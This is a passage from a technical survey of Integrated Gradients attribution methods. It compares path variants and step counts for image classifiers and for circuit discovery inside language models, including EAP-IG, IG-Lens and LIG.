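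Guided IG does not satisfy linearity. It gives the same scores as IG for each of the two terms on its own, so linearity would require scores of 3.5 and −2.5 for the sum. Guided IG gives the sum different scores because its path depends on the model, and the path for the sum differs from the paths for its parts. It still satisfies completeness, as well as symmetry for a given model.

With 200 steps and a black baseline, Guided IG overlapped better with hand-drawn object boxes than IG did on an Inception network, scoring 0.712 against 0.655. An edge detector scored 0.610. On retinal scans, however, Guided IG scored 0.619 against IG's 0.833. Forcing its path to meet the straight line at 20 evenly spaced anchor points raised its score to 0.863. Anchors bring the result closer to IG's, so the unconstrained path caused the low score on those scans.

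Guided IG also converges poorly. In the RiemannOpt experiments, its relative completeness error was 0.786 at 16 samples, 0.788 at 32, 0.725 at 64 and 0.612 at 128. Optimizing the spacing barely helped, giving an error of 0.610 at 128 samples. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* suggests that this is because the path depends on the number and position of the samples. Adding steps then changes the integral as well as its approximation.

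The jumps are also long. If only a tenth of the pixels move at each step, each of those pixels moves about ten times as far as it would in one step on the straight line. A typical pixel covers its full range in about 13 jumps with 128 steps, and in fewer than two with 16 steps. The algorithm picks pixels whose gradients are small at the start of a jump, so a sum that uses those starting gradients probably misses much of the change that follows. Smaller fractions and more steps would help, but the steps for one photograph must run in sequence because each depends on the last.

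### Blur IG

A blurred copy of the input can serve as a baseline for ordinary IG, which then mixes the blurred and sharp pictures in changing proportions. Blur IG, from Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, sharpens the picture gradually instead. Writing L(s) for the photograph after Gaussian blurring of strength s, the score of a pixel is

∫ [∂F(L(s)) / ∂L(s)] × [∂L(s) / ∂s] ds, from s = ∞ to s = 0

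where both derivatives are taken at that pixel. In practice the path starts at a large finite s.

Blurring removes detail without creating new bright or dark spots, so the path shouldn't add features that the photograph doesn't contain, which can happen when the image fades in from random noise. Xu and colleagues list another advantage, that the method needs no separate baseline, although the heavily blurred photograph serves as one, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original and blurred photographs.

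Blur IG stays linear because its path doesn't depend on the model. It lacks IG's symmetry property, by which two features with the same role in the model and the same values get the same score, because how a pixel changes under blurring depends on its neighbours. Xu and colleagues argue that symmetry makes sense only for inputs without a spatial layout. A pixel can get a nonzero score even if it has the same value at both ends of the path, because it may change in between.

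In one example that supports Blur IG well, the model correctly classified a container as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the label on the packaging, while IG with a random baseline highlighted the top. The model classified similar containers without the label as "water jug", so the label mattered. The average results are less striking, with an overlap with object boxes of 0.738 for Blur IG, 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.729 for IG averaged over black and white baselines.

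With evenly spaced points, Blur IG is harder to integrate than IG because the image hardly changes until about the last tenth of the path. Its relative completeness error on InceptionV3 was 0.886 at 16 steps and 0.114 at 128. RiemannOpt helps most here, reducing those errors to 0.269 and 0.041. With its optimized spacing, 16 steps were as accurate as 64 evenly spaced ones.

### Changing what each step contributes

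Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, leave the path alone and change the sum. IDGI works on top of IG, Guided IG or Blur IG. If the output changes by d between two neighbouring points and the gradient at the first is (g₁, …, gₙ), that step adds

d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²)

to the score of feature i. Each step thus hands out exactly the change in output, in proportion to the squared gradients. Yang and colleagues split each step into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, which they call the noise direction, and discard the second. They say explicitly that numerical error is not their target.

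Squaring the gradients also discards their signs. For F = 3x₁ − 2x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives 3 and −2, while IDGI gives 9/13 and 4/13, so x₂ appears to raise the output when it actually lowers it. IDGI also loses linearity, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Its scores add up to the output difference even with a single step, so the completeness check can't detect too few steps.

Integrated Decision Gradients, the method of Walker and colleagues, multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along the path, h(α):

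score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(α) × h(α) dα

Flat stretches have h = 0, so they add nothing to the scores. But the scores add up to the integral of h² instead of h, so completeness fails. Doubling the model's output quadruples every score, so linearity fails as well. Both failures occur even when the output never decreases, although the paper argues that its method keeps IG's properties in that case.

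On the saturation example, the exact scores of the four methods that apply are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |
| Guided IG | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| IG with IDGI | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 5.5 | −0.5 | 5 |

Removing x₂ changes the output as much as removing x₁ does, but the two methods that remove the flat part make x₂ look almost irrelevant.

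The fixed weighting of Kamalov and colleagues is a milder option and stays linear. If the baselines are spread evenly along the path, the sum of the scores falls short of the output difference by the average output along the path minus the output at the baseline.

On real classifiers, Integrated Decision Gradients did best in all twelve of Walker and colleagues' comparisons. For ResNet-101, its insertion score was 0.592, against 0.498 for IG and 0.547 for Guided IG. Step placement mattered more for Integrated Decision Gradients than for plain IG, because multiplying by the slope concentrates the integrand in a short stretch of the path. In a separate comparison on the same network, placing steps by logit growth raised the score from 0.546 to 0.586. In an illustrated example, 50 steps placed this way gave as clear a picture as 600 evenly spaced steps.

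### Whether IDGI's advantage survives more steps

The insertion score measures how quickly the class probability recovers when someone adds pixels to an empty or blurred picture in order of their scores. Yang and colleagues reported that IDGI raised it for all three underlying methods on all eleven networks, always with 200 steps. *Strengthening Interpretability* repeated the experiment on ten networks and varied the step count. Each cell gives the insertion score of plain IG and then of IG with IDGI:

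| Steps | InceptionV3 | DenseNet121 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.111 / 0.195 | 0.107 / 0.139 | 0.057 / 0.090 |
| 16 | 0.125 / 0.302 | 0.115 / 0.189 | 0.058 / 0.092 |
| 32 | 0.129 / 0.382 | 0.124 / 0.290 | 0.058 / 0.094 |
| 64 | 0.133 / 0.409 | 0.127 / 0.357 | 0.059 / 0.099 |
| 128 | 0.135 / 0.419 | 0.127 / 0.374 | 0.062 / 0.120 |

IDGI's gain over plain IG grows with the step count, and it was larger at 128 steps than at 8 on all ten networks. RiemannOpt's gain in accuracy shrank as the step count rose. Plain IG levels off at a low score, while IDGI levels off at a higher one or, on ResNet50V2, is still climbing. This suggests that IDGI isn't compensating for a rough sum, because its lead would then shrink as plain IG became more accurate.

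IDGI needs more steps than IG. The reproduction attributes this to IDGI treating the model as linear between neighbouring points when it follows the gradient to the next output level. This approximation works only if the output changes little from one point to the next.

The reproduction also found exceptions to the claim that IDGI always helps. IDGI slightly lowered the insertion score of Blur IG on three networks, for example from 0.430 to 0.423 on ResNet101V2. These exceptions are somewhat doubtful, because the reproduction's scores for plain Blur IG suggest a difference in set-up rather than a property of the methods. Its score was 0.039 on VGG16 but 0.256 on the closely related VGG19, whereas Yang and colleagues had found 0.192 and 0.206.

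### Path methods from 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* has some of the strongest recent results for a new path. It writes the difference between photograph and baseline as a sum of simple patterns, using the singular value decomposition, and fades in the strong patterns before the weak ones:

γ(α) = x′ + Σ φₖ(α) σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Here σₖ is the strength of pattern k, uₖvₖᵀ is the pattern itself, and φₖ rises from 0 to 1. In the default setting, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40 percent of the path and the weakest over the last 40 percent. The path does not depend on the model, so the method satisfies linearity as well as completeness. The method takes about 16 percent longer than IG.

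With 200 steps and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the method scored 0.342 on the difference between insertion and deletion scores, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG, 0.251 for Guided IG and 0.159 for IG. It came first in seven of nine combinations of data set and network, but a small trial on text found no such advantage. According to the paper, the method's path is optimal for rebuilding the picture from few patterns, but this doesn't make the scores faithful to the model.

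The spectral method, Guided IG and IG all started from a black image, so the differences between them come from the path. Blur IG started from a blurred photograph, so its lead over IG could come from the baseline as well as the path, and a fair test of the two paths would have to use the same baseline for both.

Kavak and Wachinger ran that kind of test on paths from image generators, the approach of *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*. This approach runs a generator backwards from the photograph to a noise picture, uses the noise picture as the baseline, and integrates along the generator's curved route. They replaced the curved route with a straight line between the same endpoints. With one generator, the straight line did better in 33 of 48 tests and worse in 3. With the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the remaining 25. Giving each photograph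 a noise picture from a different photograph improved the deletion score in all twelve settings.

They then dropped the generator and drew the baseline from ordinary random noise. Averages over three data sets and two networks:

| Method | Gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 100 | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Guided IG | 100 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
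| Blur IG | 100 | 0.203 | 0.302 |
| Best generator path | 100 | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| Straight line, one noise baseline | 100 | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| 16 random paths, one noise baseline | 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.417 |
| Straight lines, 16 noise baselines | 1,600 | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Averaging the scores from straight-line paths over 16 noise baselines came first among 15 methods on seven of nine measures. The deletion and insertion tests probably favour noise baselines, because they fill missing pixels with the average colour, which is closer to the middle of the noise than to black. But the method also came first on two of the three tests that check whether the scores fall on the object, and those tests don't replace any pixels.

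The comparison of 15 methods left out the spectral path and paths through the compressed representation of an image model. Martino and Tschiatschek describe further variants, such as Geodesic IG, which follows the shortest path when distance is measured by the model's sensitivity. Still, researchers can credit a new path's curve for an improvement only if the path outperforms a straight line from the same baseline.

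### Why insertion scores can't measure integration error

The insertion test uses only the pixels' ranking by score, so halving every score would leave the result unchanged even though the total would be off by 50 percent. The completeness error, by contrast, equals the quadrature error of the total. Feng and colleagues prove this for the right Riemann sum.

The RiemannOpt paper reports insertion scores up to 20 percent higher, but acknowledges that the test was not designed to show how close a sum is to the integral. It considers it reasonable to assume that the true scores would generally do better than a noisy approximation. The step-count tables in the reproduction of IDGI give only weak support for that assumption. Between 8 and 128 steps, plain IG on ResNet50V2 improved from 0.057 to 0.062, while Blur IG on DenseNet169 worsened from 0.102 to 0.088.

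A large gain in insertion score does not show that the integral has become more accurate. IDGI, for example, tripled IG's insertion score on InceptionV3 at 128 steps, but it approximates a different integral. A paper that claims a smaller integration error needs to compare each feature's attribution with the exact value, which Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can compute for some networks, or with the value the same formula gives at a much higher step count.

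## Counting steps when attributing to parts inside a language model

The features in IG can be pixels or words, but they can also be activations, the numbers a language model computes on the way to its answer. Researchers who use IG on activations are usually looking for a circuit, a small set of the model's parts that carries out one task. They often take only 5 steps, while the usual software default is 50.

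### A second prompt as the baseline

In this work, the parts of a language model are mainly its attention heads, which move information between words, and its MLPs, which process each word separately. Each part connects to every later part, so GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections.

The direct way to test a connection is activation patching, which needs two prompts. The first might describe Mary and John going to a shop and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second replaces the second "John" with "Sally", so that neither "Mary" nor "John" is the obvious answer. The researcher reruns the first prompt with one connection set to the value it had in the second, and measures how much this lowers the logit of "Mary" relative to that of "John". Testing every connection takes over 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts.

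Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects from one gradient. The score of the connection from part u to part v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

where zᵤ is the output of u on the first prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the second, and L is a loss, such as minus the logit difference. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC, an automated method based on patching, and much faster.

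The second prompt is the baseline, so it affects what the scores measure, just as an input baseline does. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the second prompt must also line up with the first.

### From one gradient to five

A single gradient misses a connection's effect if the loss is flat at the first prompt, as with 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The worst case is a loss that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those for the first prompt, such as the KL divergence. This loss is at its minimum at the first prompt, so the gradient there is 0 and EAP gives every connection a score of 0.

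Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with IG. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every part.
2. Mix the two prompts' word embeddings at m evenly spaced positions, ending at the first prompt. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient of L for the input of every part.
3. Average the m gradients and multiply the average by z′ᵤ − zᵤ to get the score of each connection.
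4. Build the circuit backwards from the output. At each turn, add the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a part already in the circuit.

With m = 1, this formula is EAP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that a widely used implementation takes its single gradient at the second prompt instead. The two conventions are again the right and left sums. At 5 steps, their average gradients still differ by a fifth of the difference between the gradients at the two prompts.

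### A total that stays wrong

EAP-IG mixes the prompts at the input, but it multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change. This treats the activation as if it also moved in a straight line, which it generally doesn't. For example, suppose an input x goes from 0 to 1, a hidden activation is h = x², and the output is F = h². The output rises by 1, and all of the rise passes through h.

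| Steps | Average gradient × total change in h | Each gradient × change in h over that step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.880 | 1.264 |
| 50 | 0.687 | 1.027 |
| 500 | 0.669 | 1.003 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 1 |

With the first formula, the total levels off a third below the change in output, and 5 steps happen to come closer to it than 500. The completeness error here doesn't measure quadrature error, because the formula doesn't converge to the change in output.

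The second formula, called conductance, does converge to it. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, call the first formula "technically mathematically incorrect", but found that the two performed about equally well in practice. A third option is to mix the activations themselves, one layer at a time. This also puts each activation on a straight path, but the number of passes through the model grows with both the number of layers and the number of steps.

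### What the comparisons found

Hanna and colleagues found circuits that were about equally good at every step count they tried from 3 to 50. Two steps gave a poor circuit for the task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, so they chose 5 steps to leave a margin.

They also tried averaging only the gradients at the two prompts. This matched or beat EAP-IG with 5 steps on five of six tasks, while EAP-IG with 2 steps did worse. Averaging the gradients at the two ends is the trapezoid rule with a single interval, whereas EAP-IG with 2 steps takes its gradients halfway along the path and at the first prompt. Both methods average two gradients, so the difference in results came from where on the path the gradients were taken.

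Five steps then became a convention. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) used five steps on Hanna and colleagues' recommendation, and so did the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark keeps between 0.1 and 100 percent of the connections, sets the rest to their values from the second prompt, and measures how well the remaining circuit does the task.

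Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG performed best on average, but its lead over EAP, which uses a single gradient, was small on their measure of the distance between circuit and full model. On this measure, where 0 is best, EAP-IG averaged 0.068 and EAP 0.075 across their eleven combinations of model and task. EAP would have been slightly ahead without one combination, the Mary-and-John task with Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02 and EAP 0.15.

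The gain can be larger for smaller parts of the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) selected individual neurons in Llama-3.2-1B and set everything outside the circuit to zero. The EAP-IG circuit kept 24 percent of the model's performance on the task, while the EAP circuit scored −35 percent, meaning it ranked the wrong answer above the right one.

Arora and colleagues ran the most informative comparison of step counts, on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. Higher scores are better, and a random ranking gets about 0.25.

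| Gradients per pair of prompts | Ranking whole parts | Ranking connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at the first prompt | 0.46 | not reported |
| 1, at a random position | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 30 | 1.29 | not reported |

Five steps were nearly as good as 10 for ranking connections, but clearly worse for ranking whole parts. On both Qwen tasks, the 5-step ranking of parts was no better than a random one. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the score on the Mary-and-John task from 0.25 to 1.37.

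A single gradient at a random position did as well as 10 evenly spaced ones. Each ranking is an average over 100 to 1,000 pairs of prompts, so together the random positions cover the path between the two prompts. A fixed five-step grid uses the same positions for every pair, and its errors may all be in the same direction. In the paper's formula, one of those positions is the first prompt, where the gradient gets a fifth of the weight and gave poor rankings when used alone. That may explain the poor result at 5 steps, and a midpoint sum would be an easy test because it avoids both ends.

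### Why more steps soon stop helping

Beyond about 10 steps, the number of steps is no longer the main limit. Arora and colleagues' method, which trains a ranking to preserve the model's performance, scored 2.06 for parts and 6.59 for connections. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts that work against the right answer. On the four larger models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), EAP-IG with 10 steps found circuits that kept 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 percent.

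Even exact scores for individual connections wouldn't guarantee a good circuit. Activation patching has no quadrature error, yet on the Mary-and-John task with Qwen-2.5 its circuits' distance from the full model was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they used too few examples for activation patching, but they also note that the method tests each connection alone, while a circuit leaves out thousands at once. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) similarly argues that replacing the activations outside the circuit takes the model off the path along which EAP-IG computed its scores.

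Changing the path hasn't clearly helped either. *EAP-GP* (2025) used a different path to avoid flat stretches and reported better circuits than EAP-IG on GPT-2 models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) later compared the two methods on the Mary-and-John task and the task about the war's end year, and reported that EAP-IG found better circuits on both tasks in both models it tested.

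### When a ranking needs few steps

Hanna and colleagues suggest that a handful of steps is enough for them partly because the scores don't have to be accurate. A circuit of 1 to 2 percent of GPT-2 small's connections depends only on which 325 to 650 of them score highest, so it stays the same if every score is 20 percent too low. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects measured by patching. Its top 50 connections overlapped more with patching's top 50 than EAP's did, even though its full ranking was worse.

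The other suggested reason is that the two prompts are close together. In the Mary-and-John example, only one word's embedding changes along the path, whereas every pixel changes on the path from a black baseline to a photograph. The path also avoids the all-zero embeddings that can cause a spike at a LayerNorm. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by checking whether a more distant second prompt needs more steps.

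One bad score can still make a ranking fail. In a subject-verb agreement task, EAP missed the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP, which the model can't do without. Many of the parts EAP selected had no input left inside the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed those parts, nothing remained of EAP's circuits with 100 and 200 connections.

Using few steps is also risky when many scores lie close to the cutoff. If two connections score 1.00 and 0.95 and each score could be off by 10 percent, we can't tell which one belongs in the circuit. As with words, a claim about the size or sign of one head's contribution needs an accurate integral. Using few steps is also risky with a single pair of prompts, because there are no other pairs to average out the errors.

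### IG-Lens: exact totals from differences

Another way to avoid quadrature error is to stop using gradients. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer of a language model the probability of the predicted word arises. Let f(h) be the probability that the model's final step reads out of a hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents one position in the text. The path starts at an average hidden state and runs in straight segments through the hidden states of the chosen layers. Each layer gets the integral over the segment that ends at it, and that integral is simply

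f(h at this layer) − f(h at the previous chosen layer)

IG-Lens divides each segment into m steps and adds up the changes in f from one point to the next. The intermediate values cancel, so the total is correct for any m, apart from rounding. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 4 and 64 steps gave the same total. A single step would also be enough, and the method would then be equivalent to subtracting successive readings of the logit lens. The logit lens is an older tool that applies the model's final stage to intermediate layers.

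By contrast, the ordinary sum of gradients had an error of order 1/m at small step counts. Nguyen describes that sum as using midpoints, so its error on such a smooth readout should eventually shrink as 1/m².

The guarantee covers each layer separately, so errors in two layers can't cancel, as they could if it covered only the total. But a layer gets credit only for what the final step can read directly from its hidden state, not for preparing information that later layers need but the final step can't read yet. The scores also depend on which layers the user picks. For the word "capital" in one answer, layer 12 got 0.959 of a total of 1.000, but it was the first layer on the list, so its score includes the work of all the layers before it. Nguyen acknowledges both limits and proposes checking the results by disabling layers.

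IG-Lens doesn't show how a layer's contribution divides among its neurons or attention heads. Suppose the readout is h₁³ + h₂, and h₁ and h₂ both rise from 0 to 1. The layer's score is exactly 2 for any number of steps m, but dividing it into 1 for h₁ and 1 for h₂ requires gradients. A right Riemann sum with 10 steps gives 1.155 and 1. Scaling these to add up to 2 gives 1.072 and 0.928, which are both wrong.

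### LIG: attention and MLP against the whole layer

When a layer is divided into modules, each module needs its own baseline. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) tested whether IG scores for a layer's attention heads and MLP combine into the scores for the whole layer. They used BERT-base, 1,700 sentences and typically 32 steps. They computed each input word's share of the change in each output word, once for the whole layer and once by multiplying the shares into and out of each head and adding up the products. The distance below is 0 when the two lists of shares agree.

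| Baseline for the whole layer | Baseline for attention | Baseline for the MLP | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Output word's own vector, with its own share estimated | Zeros | 0.769 |
| Zeros | Zeros | Zeros | 0.777 |
| Output word's own vector | Output word's own vector | Zeros | 0.214 |
| Output word's own vector | Output word's own vector | Attention's output at its baseline | 0.214 |
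| Output word's own vector | Output word's own vector, with its own share estimated | Zeros | 0.239 |

The "own vector" baseline gives every word in the sentence the vector of the word whose output is being studied. Among the best combinations, switching the MLP's baseline changed the distance by at most 0.001. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the attention baseline matters most, but they list only the three best combinations for each whole-layer baseline, so it is unclear how much a bad attention baseline would worsen the results.

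They also warn against comparing distances across different whole-layer baselines, such as 0.214 with 0.769. Part of the closer agreement is automatic because a word that equals its baseline gets a score of 0, so with the own-vector baseline the output word has a share of 0 in both lists.

Both lists of shares add up to 1 whether or not they agree, so checking the total doesn't help find errors here either. Suzuki and colleagues don't report distances at other step counts, so it's unclear how much of the 0.214 distance is quadrature error. Some disagreement would probably remain even with exact integrals, because each module has its own path and multiplying shares from separate paths doesn't generally give the shares for the whole layer.
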